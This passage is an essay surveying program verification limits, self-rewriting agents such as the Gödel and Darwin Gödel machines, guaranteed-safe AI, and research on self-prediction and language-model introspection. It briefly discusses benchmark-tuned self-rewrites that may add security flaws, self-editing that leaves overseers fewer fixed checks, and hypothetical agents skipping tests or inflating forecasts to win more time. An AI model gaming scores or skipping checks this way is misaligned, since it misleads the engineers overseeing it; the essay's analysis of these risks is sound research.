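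Hoare wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" could in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted the passage without those four words, and a mathematician wrote in to complain. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer's argument defeats Hoare's claim if the word means the physical surroundings, but not if it means the model.

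Barwise thought that both sides were prone to a "Fallacy of Identification", mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. But every use of mathematics in science or engineering involves a gap between the two, and engineers still use mathematics to build reliable bridges. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise discusses, argued that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart but comes so close that the difference hardly matters. Dobson and Randell were more modest about what a proof achieves. They held that nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly, and that a correctness proof only rules out certain kinds of error.

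Three decades later, Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program, including one on real hardware, provably meets a specification that is trivially true. The refutation also shows how little a proof may be worth, because an engineer learns nothing from a proof that the login service meets a specification that anything would meet.

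Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether. Some people did hold that view. In his reply, McCarthy described the goal of program verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases, although he also listed faulty machines, manuals, compilers, verifiers and specifications as reasons a verified program might fail.

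Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do. How much this matters in practice depends on how often and where verified programs fail, which researchers can measure.

### What went wrong in verified software

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so even if a proof about the source code is correct, a faulty compiler can produce a program that doesn't behave as proved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations, and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct result, so if the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tested both crashed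 and silently produced wrong code.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness for most of its stages. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first processes the source code. Two more bugs came from a false model of the machine. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a 16-bit field, so the compiler generated instructions with numbers too large for that field. The next tool in the chain detected the error.

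The middle stages of a compiler, which rewrite code to make it faster, accounted for 49 of the 79 faults that Csmith found in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM. It found none in the same stages of CompCert, which are covered by proofs. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the early stages. In early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. Csmith's random programs didn't include strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the tests can't rule out faults in how CompCert handles them.

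Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in larger programs. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together and keep going when some of them fail, by following a protocol for exchanging messages. The researchers chose three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated network messages, changed their order and interrupted writes to disk. They found 16 bugs:

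| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. |
| The specification | 2 | A check on client software tested something that was already certain, so it could never fail. |
| The verification tools | 3 | When the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool reported that the proof had succeeded. |

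Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the world outside the proof. For example, Verdi's code relied on a single read from the network returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Nine of these 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. One of them affected code generated from the verified part itself, because the proof didn't account for finite memory. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server used up its stack, the memory set aside for unfinished function calls.

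The other specification bug concerned duplicate requests. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, because the specification never required each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers already knew this and didn't regard it as a bug. They thought this guarantee wasn't part of the property they had set out to prove, but Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it.

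The tool bugs are more worrying, because a developer may believe there is a proof when there isn't one. McCarthy expected that a bug in a verifier would be unlikely to make it wrongly certify its own correctness. In IronFleet, a mismatched software library crashed the proof searcher, and the tool that managed the process then accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. This doesn't clearly contradict McCarthy's expectation, because the bug was in a supporting tool and not in the part that reasons about proofs.

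Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its specification only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide a mistake by the programmer.

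They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are mature products with many more features and users. In a mailing-list thread named after the study, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other ways of making software reliable with the same resources. Both studies show that proof works well on the parts it covers, but neither shows that it is the best use of an engineer's time.

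Verifying only a program's design gives less protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification of its core, but Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in reporting such bugs, but it's hard to dispute that a proof about a design doesn't cover mistakes that programmers, human or AI, make when turning it into code.

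### From proving a rewrite to testing it

In his reply to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer mentioned cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight. Nobody can verify such a program in advance, so the missile would have to establish that each new program is correct as it writes it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a theoretical design for a general machine that does this.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The search produces pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that making it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. A typical utility is

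u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present step t, and T is the last step of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ that the machine may not know exactly.

The machine might find a better rewrite if it keeps its current code and continues searching, so it accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

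Apart from describing the initial program, the axioms cover the same three places where a proof can fail. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, environment axioms restrict how the world may respond, and reward axioms define success. If any of them is false, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. A cautious designer could assume very little about the environment, such as only that some computable process generates it. Such a weak assumption is more likely to be true, but makes it harder to prove that any particular rewrite will help.

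A Gödel machine has difficulty approving a successor that uses the same theory, and it also has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. The second limit didn't trouble Schmidhuber because he thought humans can't do much either if no proof exists, but humans can try the change and see what happens.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool could confuse the language model that runs a coding agent, even if the tool might seem certain to help. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms that describe the effects of that training.

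The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to implement it. The underlying language model stays the same. The new agent then attempts benchmark tasks, and it joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

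Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in real Python projects. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have missed the best agent. The gains carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

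On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search (from 14.0% to 38.0%), but only 16.5 points on the full set (from 14.2% to 30.7%). Some shrinkage in the gain is normal when a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, because looking at more candidates doesn't make any one proof less reliable.

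Testing narrows the machine gap considerably, because the agent runs on a real computer, where a compiler fault or a memory limit can show up as a failed task. The designer also doesn't need to write a theory of the environment, because the benchmark tasks take its place. But the results apply only to tasks like those in the benchmark. The specification gap is at least as wide as before, because the agent now aims for a score. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewrites tuned to a benchmark could introduce security flaws, and that repeated rewriting could make such problems worse. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and found no harmful behaviour.

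Passing tests is also weak evidence that an agent will almost never fail. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 200 tests, that is 1.5%. Fallenstein's self-rewriting AI had to keep its risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite. Showing this by testing would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, all representative of what the AI would later face.

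Later systems have changed what the tests measure and what the agent may edit. The Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by all its consequences, whereas a benchmark score measures only what an agent can do now. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents fixed. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets the system edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Letting a system edit more of itself makes more improvements possible, but it leaves people fewer fixed parts to rely on when they check the results.

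### Guaranteed safety and the missing world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued for going back to proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can rule out harm entirely or only limit its probability.

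A proof has two advantages over testing. It can cover situations nobody thought to try, including rare ones, and people can check it without trusting the AI that found it. The framework also makes the specification and world model explicit, so critics can examine them.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world to prove things about. Barwise made this argument in 1989 about systems such as air traffic control. Engineers have unusually good models of computers because they build computers and understand them well, but a model of the environment has to include the users' beliefs, desires and even skill with a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. Many bugs in released programs come from situations the designers never anticipated, and in a critical system there may be no chance to correct the model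 afterwards.

More effort won't remove this difficulty entirely. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in a passage that Ladkin quotes, argued that models have to leave things out because they describe the world at some level of abstraction. A world model for an AI system can therefore be good enough for a purpose but never complete, and the proof can't establish that what the model leaves out is harmless.

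In McCarthy's airport example, we can prove that the control program never clears two aeroplanes for the runway at once, and prove separately that the aeroplanes will land safely if the pilots and sensors behave as assumed. Separating the proofs gives engineers a list of assumptions to test, though the assumptions may still be false. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar when they built tests for the boundaries of the verified code. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

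That worked because the boundaries were narrow. The parts with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and the outside world was mostly networks and disks. An agent repairing a login service has a fairly narrow boundary too, and a proof that it never accepts an expired token would be worth having. The objection is much stronger for an agent that negotiates with people or manages a company, because its world model would have to include a theory of how people respond to the agent.

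## Predicting a choice one has not yet made

A model of the login service's future has to include the agent, because the service's future depends on the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent hasn't decided whether to patch the faulty module or rewrite it. The engineer wants to know now which it will choose, because a rewrite would take the service offline for an hour. She isn't asking for a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop the agent from answering. But a forecast of the agent's choice, unlike a weather forecast, may affect what it predicts.

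### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose someone tells the agent to announce either "patch" or "rewrite" and then do the other. If the agent complies, its announcement will be false, however much it knows and however fast its computer is.

Predicting a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help if the person sees the prediction and defies it. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious test subject called Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that gives him less than a 50% chance of doing something, he does it, and otherwise he doesn't. The machine predicts Bob well until the researchers show him its predictions. After that, its best possible Brier score is 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

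Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way. Since we could write D if we had H, H cannot exist.

In both cases, three assumptions conflict: that the predictor is always right, that the agent always defies it, and that the agent can consult it. For the halting problem, we give up the first. For a time traveller who sets out to kill their own grandfather, most people give up the assumption that the traveller succeeds. Askell leans towards giving up the perfect predictor in Bob's case too, but doubts that this should worry us much, because the predictions that fail are ones that influence what they predict. The chicken rule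 deliberately makes an agent defy predictions about itself, but only proofs that it won't do something.

The argument doesn't apply if the agent doesn't see the forecast before it decides. A second copy of the agent could forecast the choice and show the result only to the engineer, and nothing said so far limits how accurate that forecast could be. The argument also requires that the agent be able to act against the forecast. If the agent always does what it has announced, its announcements are always correct.

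### Why simulating oneself saves no time

The most direct way to predict the choice is to run the agent's code and see what it picks. If the decision takes ten minutes, a step-by-step simulation on the same computer takes at least ten minutes too, so the prediction arrives no sooner than the decision. The agent also cannot include a full simulation of itself in the decision, because the simulated agent would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end.

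A faster computer or a shortcut would shorten the wait. If a program counts to a billion and then always picks "patch", anyone can predict its choice by reading the last line. But Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that an accurate predictor can't always find a shortcut. Their predictor, A, predicts whether a program will stop within T steps. It may output "don't know", but any other output has to be true. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "it won't stop in time", the program stops at once, and otherwise it never stops.

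Suppose T is a million and the program needs 100 steps beyond those it uses to run A. If A took 500,000 steps to answer "it won't stop in time", the program would stop at step 500,100 and A would be wrong. If A answered "it will stop in time", the program would run forever and A would again be wrong. So A must either take almost a million steps to answer or say "don't know".

This program is unusual because it consults its own predictor. A quick and accurate forecast may be possible for a program that doesn't. But the engineer can't expect any forecaster to be both quick and accurate about every decision that depends on its forecast.

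### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a person

Someone who assumes that A is accurate can answer the question about this program without running anything. The program stops in time only if A gives a false answer, so it won't stop in time. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same idea in their main theorem, which involves three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may decline to answer. If it uses randomness, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
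- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, a track record or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The main proof is about judging whether a program always stops. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and doesn't use randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code, then loops forever if A outputs "always stops" and stops otherwise.

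1. If A answered that G always stops, G would loop forever and the answer would be false.
2. A is accurate, so it doesn't give that answer.
3. Therefore G stops.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

For systems that use randomness or might never finish, the full proof uses a program that checks a record of A's run instead of running A.

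Line 2 uses trust. Without it, a person can prove only that if A is accurate, then G stops. A may be able to prove this too, but it can't answer that G stops, because giving that answer would make the answer false. This is close to the limit Gödel found, and Panigrahy and Sharan describe their proof as a restatement of his.

The theorem is correct, but "human-level reasoning" is a very demanding standard here. A system fails it if a human can solve even one problem that the system can't, including a problem built around that system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human's solution also assumes that A is accurate. If it isn't, the human's argument is valid but rests on a false premise.

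Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem contrasts a system with others who trust it, and those others could include another AI. It therefore does not show that humans have an ability that machines lack. Panigrahy and Sharan note that developers could train a new system to solve the problem that A cannot solve, although there would then be a similar problem that the new system could not solve. They distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that machines can never match human mathematical insight.

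They also extend the theorem to other properties of programs, such as never entering a harmful state, and to systems that are only roughly right. Their version of calibration requires the probability that A answers "halts" to be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. This must hold for every program separately, whereas an agent can be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still be badly wrong about particular tasks. They show that for any system that meets this requirement and always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but for which the system never gives an answer.

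### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

These results limit how well a predictor can do. Some philosophers go further and argue that it is a mistake even to have a probability for an act while deciding whether to do it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (White, 2020) gives an example that makes this view tempting. A friend comes into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees that it would be better to spend it on repairs, but says he is only predicting what he'll do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He seems to be speculating about what he will do when it is up to him to decide.

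Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the view that, in Levi's words, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, people making a choice don't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, they don't give their options probabilities at all. The strong version applies only to the choice at hand, so Levi doesn't object to predicting one's future choices or someone else's.

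The main argument for the strong version is about betting. On a common view, your probability for an event is the betting rate you consider fair. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.45. Now suppose the agent thinks rewriting the module is worth $4 more than patching it, and someone offers it bets that it will patch. The agent should accept a bet that costs $10 and pays $15, and then patch, because the $5 gain outweighs the $4 loss. It should refuse a bet that costs $4 and pays $6, because the $2 gain is smaller than the $4 loss. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, but the agent accepts one and refuses the other. It therefore has no fair betting rate for patching and, on this view, no probability for it either.

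In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), the agent considers the bet and the act together. If it prefers to rewrite, and is offered a bet that pays $100 if it rewrites, it should be willing to pay up to $100 for the bet, because it can make sure it wins. Its betting rate for rewriting is then 1, so it is certain that it will rewrite. Levi also holds that an act isn't a real option for someone who is certain they won't do it. The agent's only option would therefore be the best one, and the rules of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to their own possible acts while they deliberate.

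Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the act they like most, however likely they are to choose it, so probabilities for their own acts would not help them decide.

### Replies to the betting argument

Rabinowicz accepts that the agent has no ordinary betting rate for its own act, but concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after placing a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, because the bet would interfere with the event. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz, 2013) rejects betting rates as a definition of belief for the same reason.

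Rabinowicz also suggests a way to measure the probability without giving the agent a new motive. The agent agrees to a price for a $200 bet on its own act, but the other party decides whether the agent will buy or sell the bet, and the agent has no idea which. Suppose its probability for the act is 0.45 and it judges the deal by the worse of the two cases. At $100 it would expect to lose $10 if it had to buy, and at $80 it would expect to lose $10 if it had to sell. It would accept only $90, and dividing this by $200 gives its probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will get. The method therefore shows that the probability could affect behaviour, but it isn't a practical way to measure it.

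Probabilities for one's own choices may be useful too. Rabinowicz points out that someone who considers an option unattractive and very unlikely can spend less time thinking about it. These probabilities can also explain why some deliberation never settles. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man believes that Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting for him there. As he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so the other city starts to look better.

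For an agent that makes plans, Hájek's most important objection is that having no probability for a choice means having none for outcomes that depend entirely on that choice. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her being worried either. Similarly, if the service will go offline if and only if the agent rewrites the module, an undecided agent couldn't tell the engineer how likely an outage is. It would be strange for rationality to demand this, especially if the agent has a record of similar choices to go on.

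James Joyce, another philosopher who defends these probabilities, gives them a limited role. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), Joyce holds that as someone deliberates, their confidence that they will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks, and deliberation usually ends when they become certain. But that confidence isn't used to calculate how good the act is. Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. He also holds that people, while deciding, are entitled to ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

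Askell points out an exception. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, a prediction affects how much he would enjoy each option, so he can reasonably take it into account.

### A disagreement partly about words

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi agree more than they seem to. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, while Levi, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey before him, does not. But both deny that people should decide what to do by gathering evidence about what they will probably do.

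In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) explain this with what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally think about what to do. Liu and Price imagine a host who asks a guest at breakfast, "Will you have toast?" and then, "Do you expect to order toast today?" While the guest is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

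They also argue that a temporary gap in one's probabilities is not unusual. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now walking round the garden thinking about new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't yet settled on a new figure. Deliberating about a choice could leave a similar gap.

Liu and Price acknowledge that other models have no such gap. A phone could predict its owner's choice from past behaviour while the owner is still deliberating. Whether the agent then has a forecast depends on whether we count the phone as part of the agent. For an AI agent, this is even more clearly a matter of definition, because a developer can build in a forecaster and keep its forecasts out of the agent's decisions.

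So the most defensible part of the thesis is about how a person uses a forecast. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, describes the thesis as a ban on taking predictions of one's choice into account while deliberating. Even this may be too strict. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that whether I will do something and whether to do it are different questions, so I can be certain of the answer to the first and still decide the second. Suppose I pay neuroscientists to make me decide, every morning at 7:30, to go for a walk. One cold morning I decide to stay on the couch, though I remain certain that they will change my mind. At 7:30 I think, "fine, I'll go." My earlier certainty neither made this decision for me nor prevented me from making it.

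Predictions of one's later choices can also be good reasons for acting now. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret sooner or later. If he reveals it now to impress people, on the grounds that he would have revealed it eventually, he is using his weakness as an excuse. If he reveals it now because he would otherwise do so when it would cause much more harm, his reasoning may be acceptable. Likewise, a coding agent that expects to skip its tests as a deadline approaches could sensibly ask the engineer to make them compulsory, but it would be reasoning badly if it skipped them today because it would skip them later anyway.

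### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose the agent forecasts its chance of repairing the service, and the engineer uses the forecast to decide how long it may work. At 30% or below, she allows ten minutes, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time. At 70% or above, she allows two hours, and it succeeds 90% of the time. In between, the success rate rises steadily with the forecast *q*:

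success rate = 0.1 + 2(*q* − 0.3)

If the agent always forecasts 90%, it gets two hours and succeeds 90% of the time, and if it always forecasts 10%, it gets ten minutes and succeeds 10% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases, with the same expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 50% is also self-confirming, but the agent would be unlikely to keep making it if it corrected its forecasts to match its record. From 55%, it would move to 60%, 70% and then 90%, and from 45%, to 40%, 30% and then 10%.

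So the agent can't use accuracy to decide which forecast to make, and the forecast with the better score can even lead to the worse outcome. If the agent succeeded only 5% of the time in ten minutes, forecasting 5% would give it a Brier score of about 0.05, better than the 0.09 it would get for forecasting 90% and usually repairing the service.

Choosing between the forecasts requires knowing what a repair is worth. In the earlier example with the 10% success rate, if each hour of work costs $20 and a repair is worth $100, the high forecast yields an average of $90 − $40 = $50, and the low one about $10 − $3 = $7. If a repair is worth only $40, the high forecast loses $4 on average and the low one gains about 70 cents. By making a forecast, the agent is in effect deciding how long to work, and the engineer may prefer to make that decision herself. She could ask for two forecasts, one for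 ten minutes' work and one for two hours', each of which would have a single correct answer.

In many ordinary tasks, the success rate is the same whatever the agent forecasts, so only one forecast is correct. Bob makes every forecast wrong, which is the opposite of the self-confirming case. He can do this only because his behaviour changes abruptly at 50%. If the real chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must be correct. The real chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the chance and the forecast must be equal at some point. For example, if Bob acted at random and did the predicted thing with probability 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Reflective oracles rely on randomness in a similar way.

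Joyce thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions are normally self-fulfilling. Suppose someone is sure that whichever of two things they believe will become true because they believe it. Following the philosopher David Velleman, Joyce argues that they may believe either one, because the evidence will support it once they do. Joyce adds that this would be wishful thinking if the belief weren't really self-fulfilling. An agent that forecasts a 90% chance of success because confidence sounds better is thinking wishfully, unless the forecast actually helps it succeed, for example by getting it more time.

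### Choosing to try and managing to succeed

Levi's argument assumes that an agent will do what it chooses to do. The agent can be sure of winning a bet that it will rewrite the module only if nothing can stop it from rewriting. Levi states this assumption in reply to Rabinowicz's point that the agent might take the bet and then not act. Joyce makes a similar assumption about acts that people regard as under their control.

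This is reasonable for ordering toast, but not for repairing a login service. The agent can choose to attempt a rewrite, but not whether the rewrite will work. Hieronymi makes the same distinction between predicting that you will lose a match because your opponent is better and deciding to lose it on purpose.

The agent's overall chance of repairing the service by a rewrite is

P(repair by rewrite) = P(it attempts a rewrite) × P(the rewrite works | it attempts one)

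Spohn and Levi object only to an agent giving a probability that it will attempt a rewrite while it is still deciding whether to do so. Their objection also rules out giving an overall probability of success, because that depends on how likely the attempt is. But the agent can still say that a rewrite would have a 70% chance of working if it attempted one. Ramsey noted that we can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. Once the engineer has told the agent to attempt the rewrite and it has accepted, the deliberation is over, and this conditional forecast is the one she needs.

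A long task also involves many later choices, such as whether to run another test or give up on a failing approach. Ramsey thought a person could ask questions about their own future actions, such as "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating their future self as if it were someone else. The agent isn't making those later choices yet, so even Levi would allow it to forecast them along with its skill. How accurately it forecasts success is then an empirical question.

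## Whether language models know their own behaviour from the inside

The engineer can ask the agent whether it will patch the faulty module or rewrite it, or she can show another language model the record of the agent's past repairs and ask that model. If the other model predicts just as well, she gains nothing by asking the agent. If the agent predicts better even though both have the same record, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

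### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison experimentally in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a question and recorded its response. Separately, they asked the model about some property of the response it would give, such as the second character, without letting it write the response first. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on many examples of this narrow task and tested it on new ones. They also trained a different model on the first model's recorded behaviour, so both predictors had learned from the same facts.

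Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

Llama may have done better because it had memorised how it usually responds. To test this kind of explanation, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model again to change its responses. Its predictions followed the new behaviour, whereas predictions based on memorised responses would have followed the old behaviour.

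The model may instead simulate itself, working out its response internally and then reading off the second character. Another model that tries this gets its own response, not Llama's. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the experiment, a sceptic suggested an even simpler explanation: fine-tuning might only have taught the model to treat "what would be the third letter of your response to this?" as "what is the third letter of the answer to this?" One of the researchers replied that getting this right consistently, where models behave differently, still suggests a minimal kind of introspection. The two seem to disagree more about whether to call this introspection than about what the model does.

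Self-simulation would also explain why the effect is limited. Binder and colleagues couldn't produce it for long responses, for tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), or for tasks unlike the training tasks. A model may be able to work out a short response before it writes anything, but it can't work out two hours of edits in advance, especially when each edit depends on test results it hasn't seen.

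### Predicting whatever is similar

Llama and GPT-4o differ in design and training, so Llama may have predicted its own behaviour best because no other model in the comparison was as similar to it. People can often predict what their identical twin will order in a restaurant by thinking about what they would order themselves, without access to the twin's mind. A stricter test would compare how well a model predicts itself with how well it predicts a nearly identical model.

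Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure used the probabilities that the model gives the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

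If the first sentence is four times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is log 4, or about 1.39. The other measure is how strongly the model favours each answer when asked which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

In the first experiment, models showed no advantage in reporting their own probabilities over those of other models. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers tended to match the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even for nonsense text with no correct answer that could make the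 models agree.

This offers another explanation of Binder and colleagues' earlier result but doesn't refute them, because the models in this study had no training in self-prediction and could answer from general knowledge of grammar. The test with changed behaviour doesn't rule this explanation out, since a model whose behaviour has changed still resembles itself more than anything else.

A second copy of the agent's model may give an engineer a useful forecast even without any special access, provided that the copy answers the question in much the same way as the working agent will make the choice.

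### Reading one's own thermometer

Models can also seem to introspect when they are only reading their own text. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. The model answered correctly, and they counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the model's report.

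*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, the models' judgements of their own temperature were no more accurate than guessing or than another model's judgements from the same text.

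Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This definition suits the engineer's purposes, because a self-report gives her nothing extra if she could replace it with an outside check that takes no more computation.

### Describing preferences learned in training

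Self-reports might be more useful for dispositions that an outsider can't see in a single conversation. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, then asked the models to describe themselves. The descriptions matched the training with significant accuracy, even though the prompts contained no examples.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the test quantitative. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. For example, if Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, a flat scoring 0.9 for height and 0.5 for size would get 72 − 20 =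 52 points, leaving aside the other three attributes. He would prefer it to a flat scoring 0.4 and 0.1, which would get 32 − 4 = 28. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

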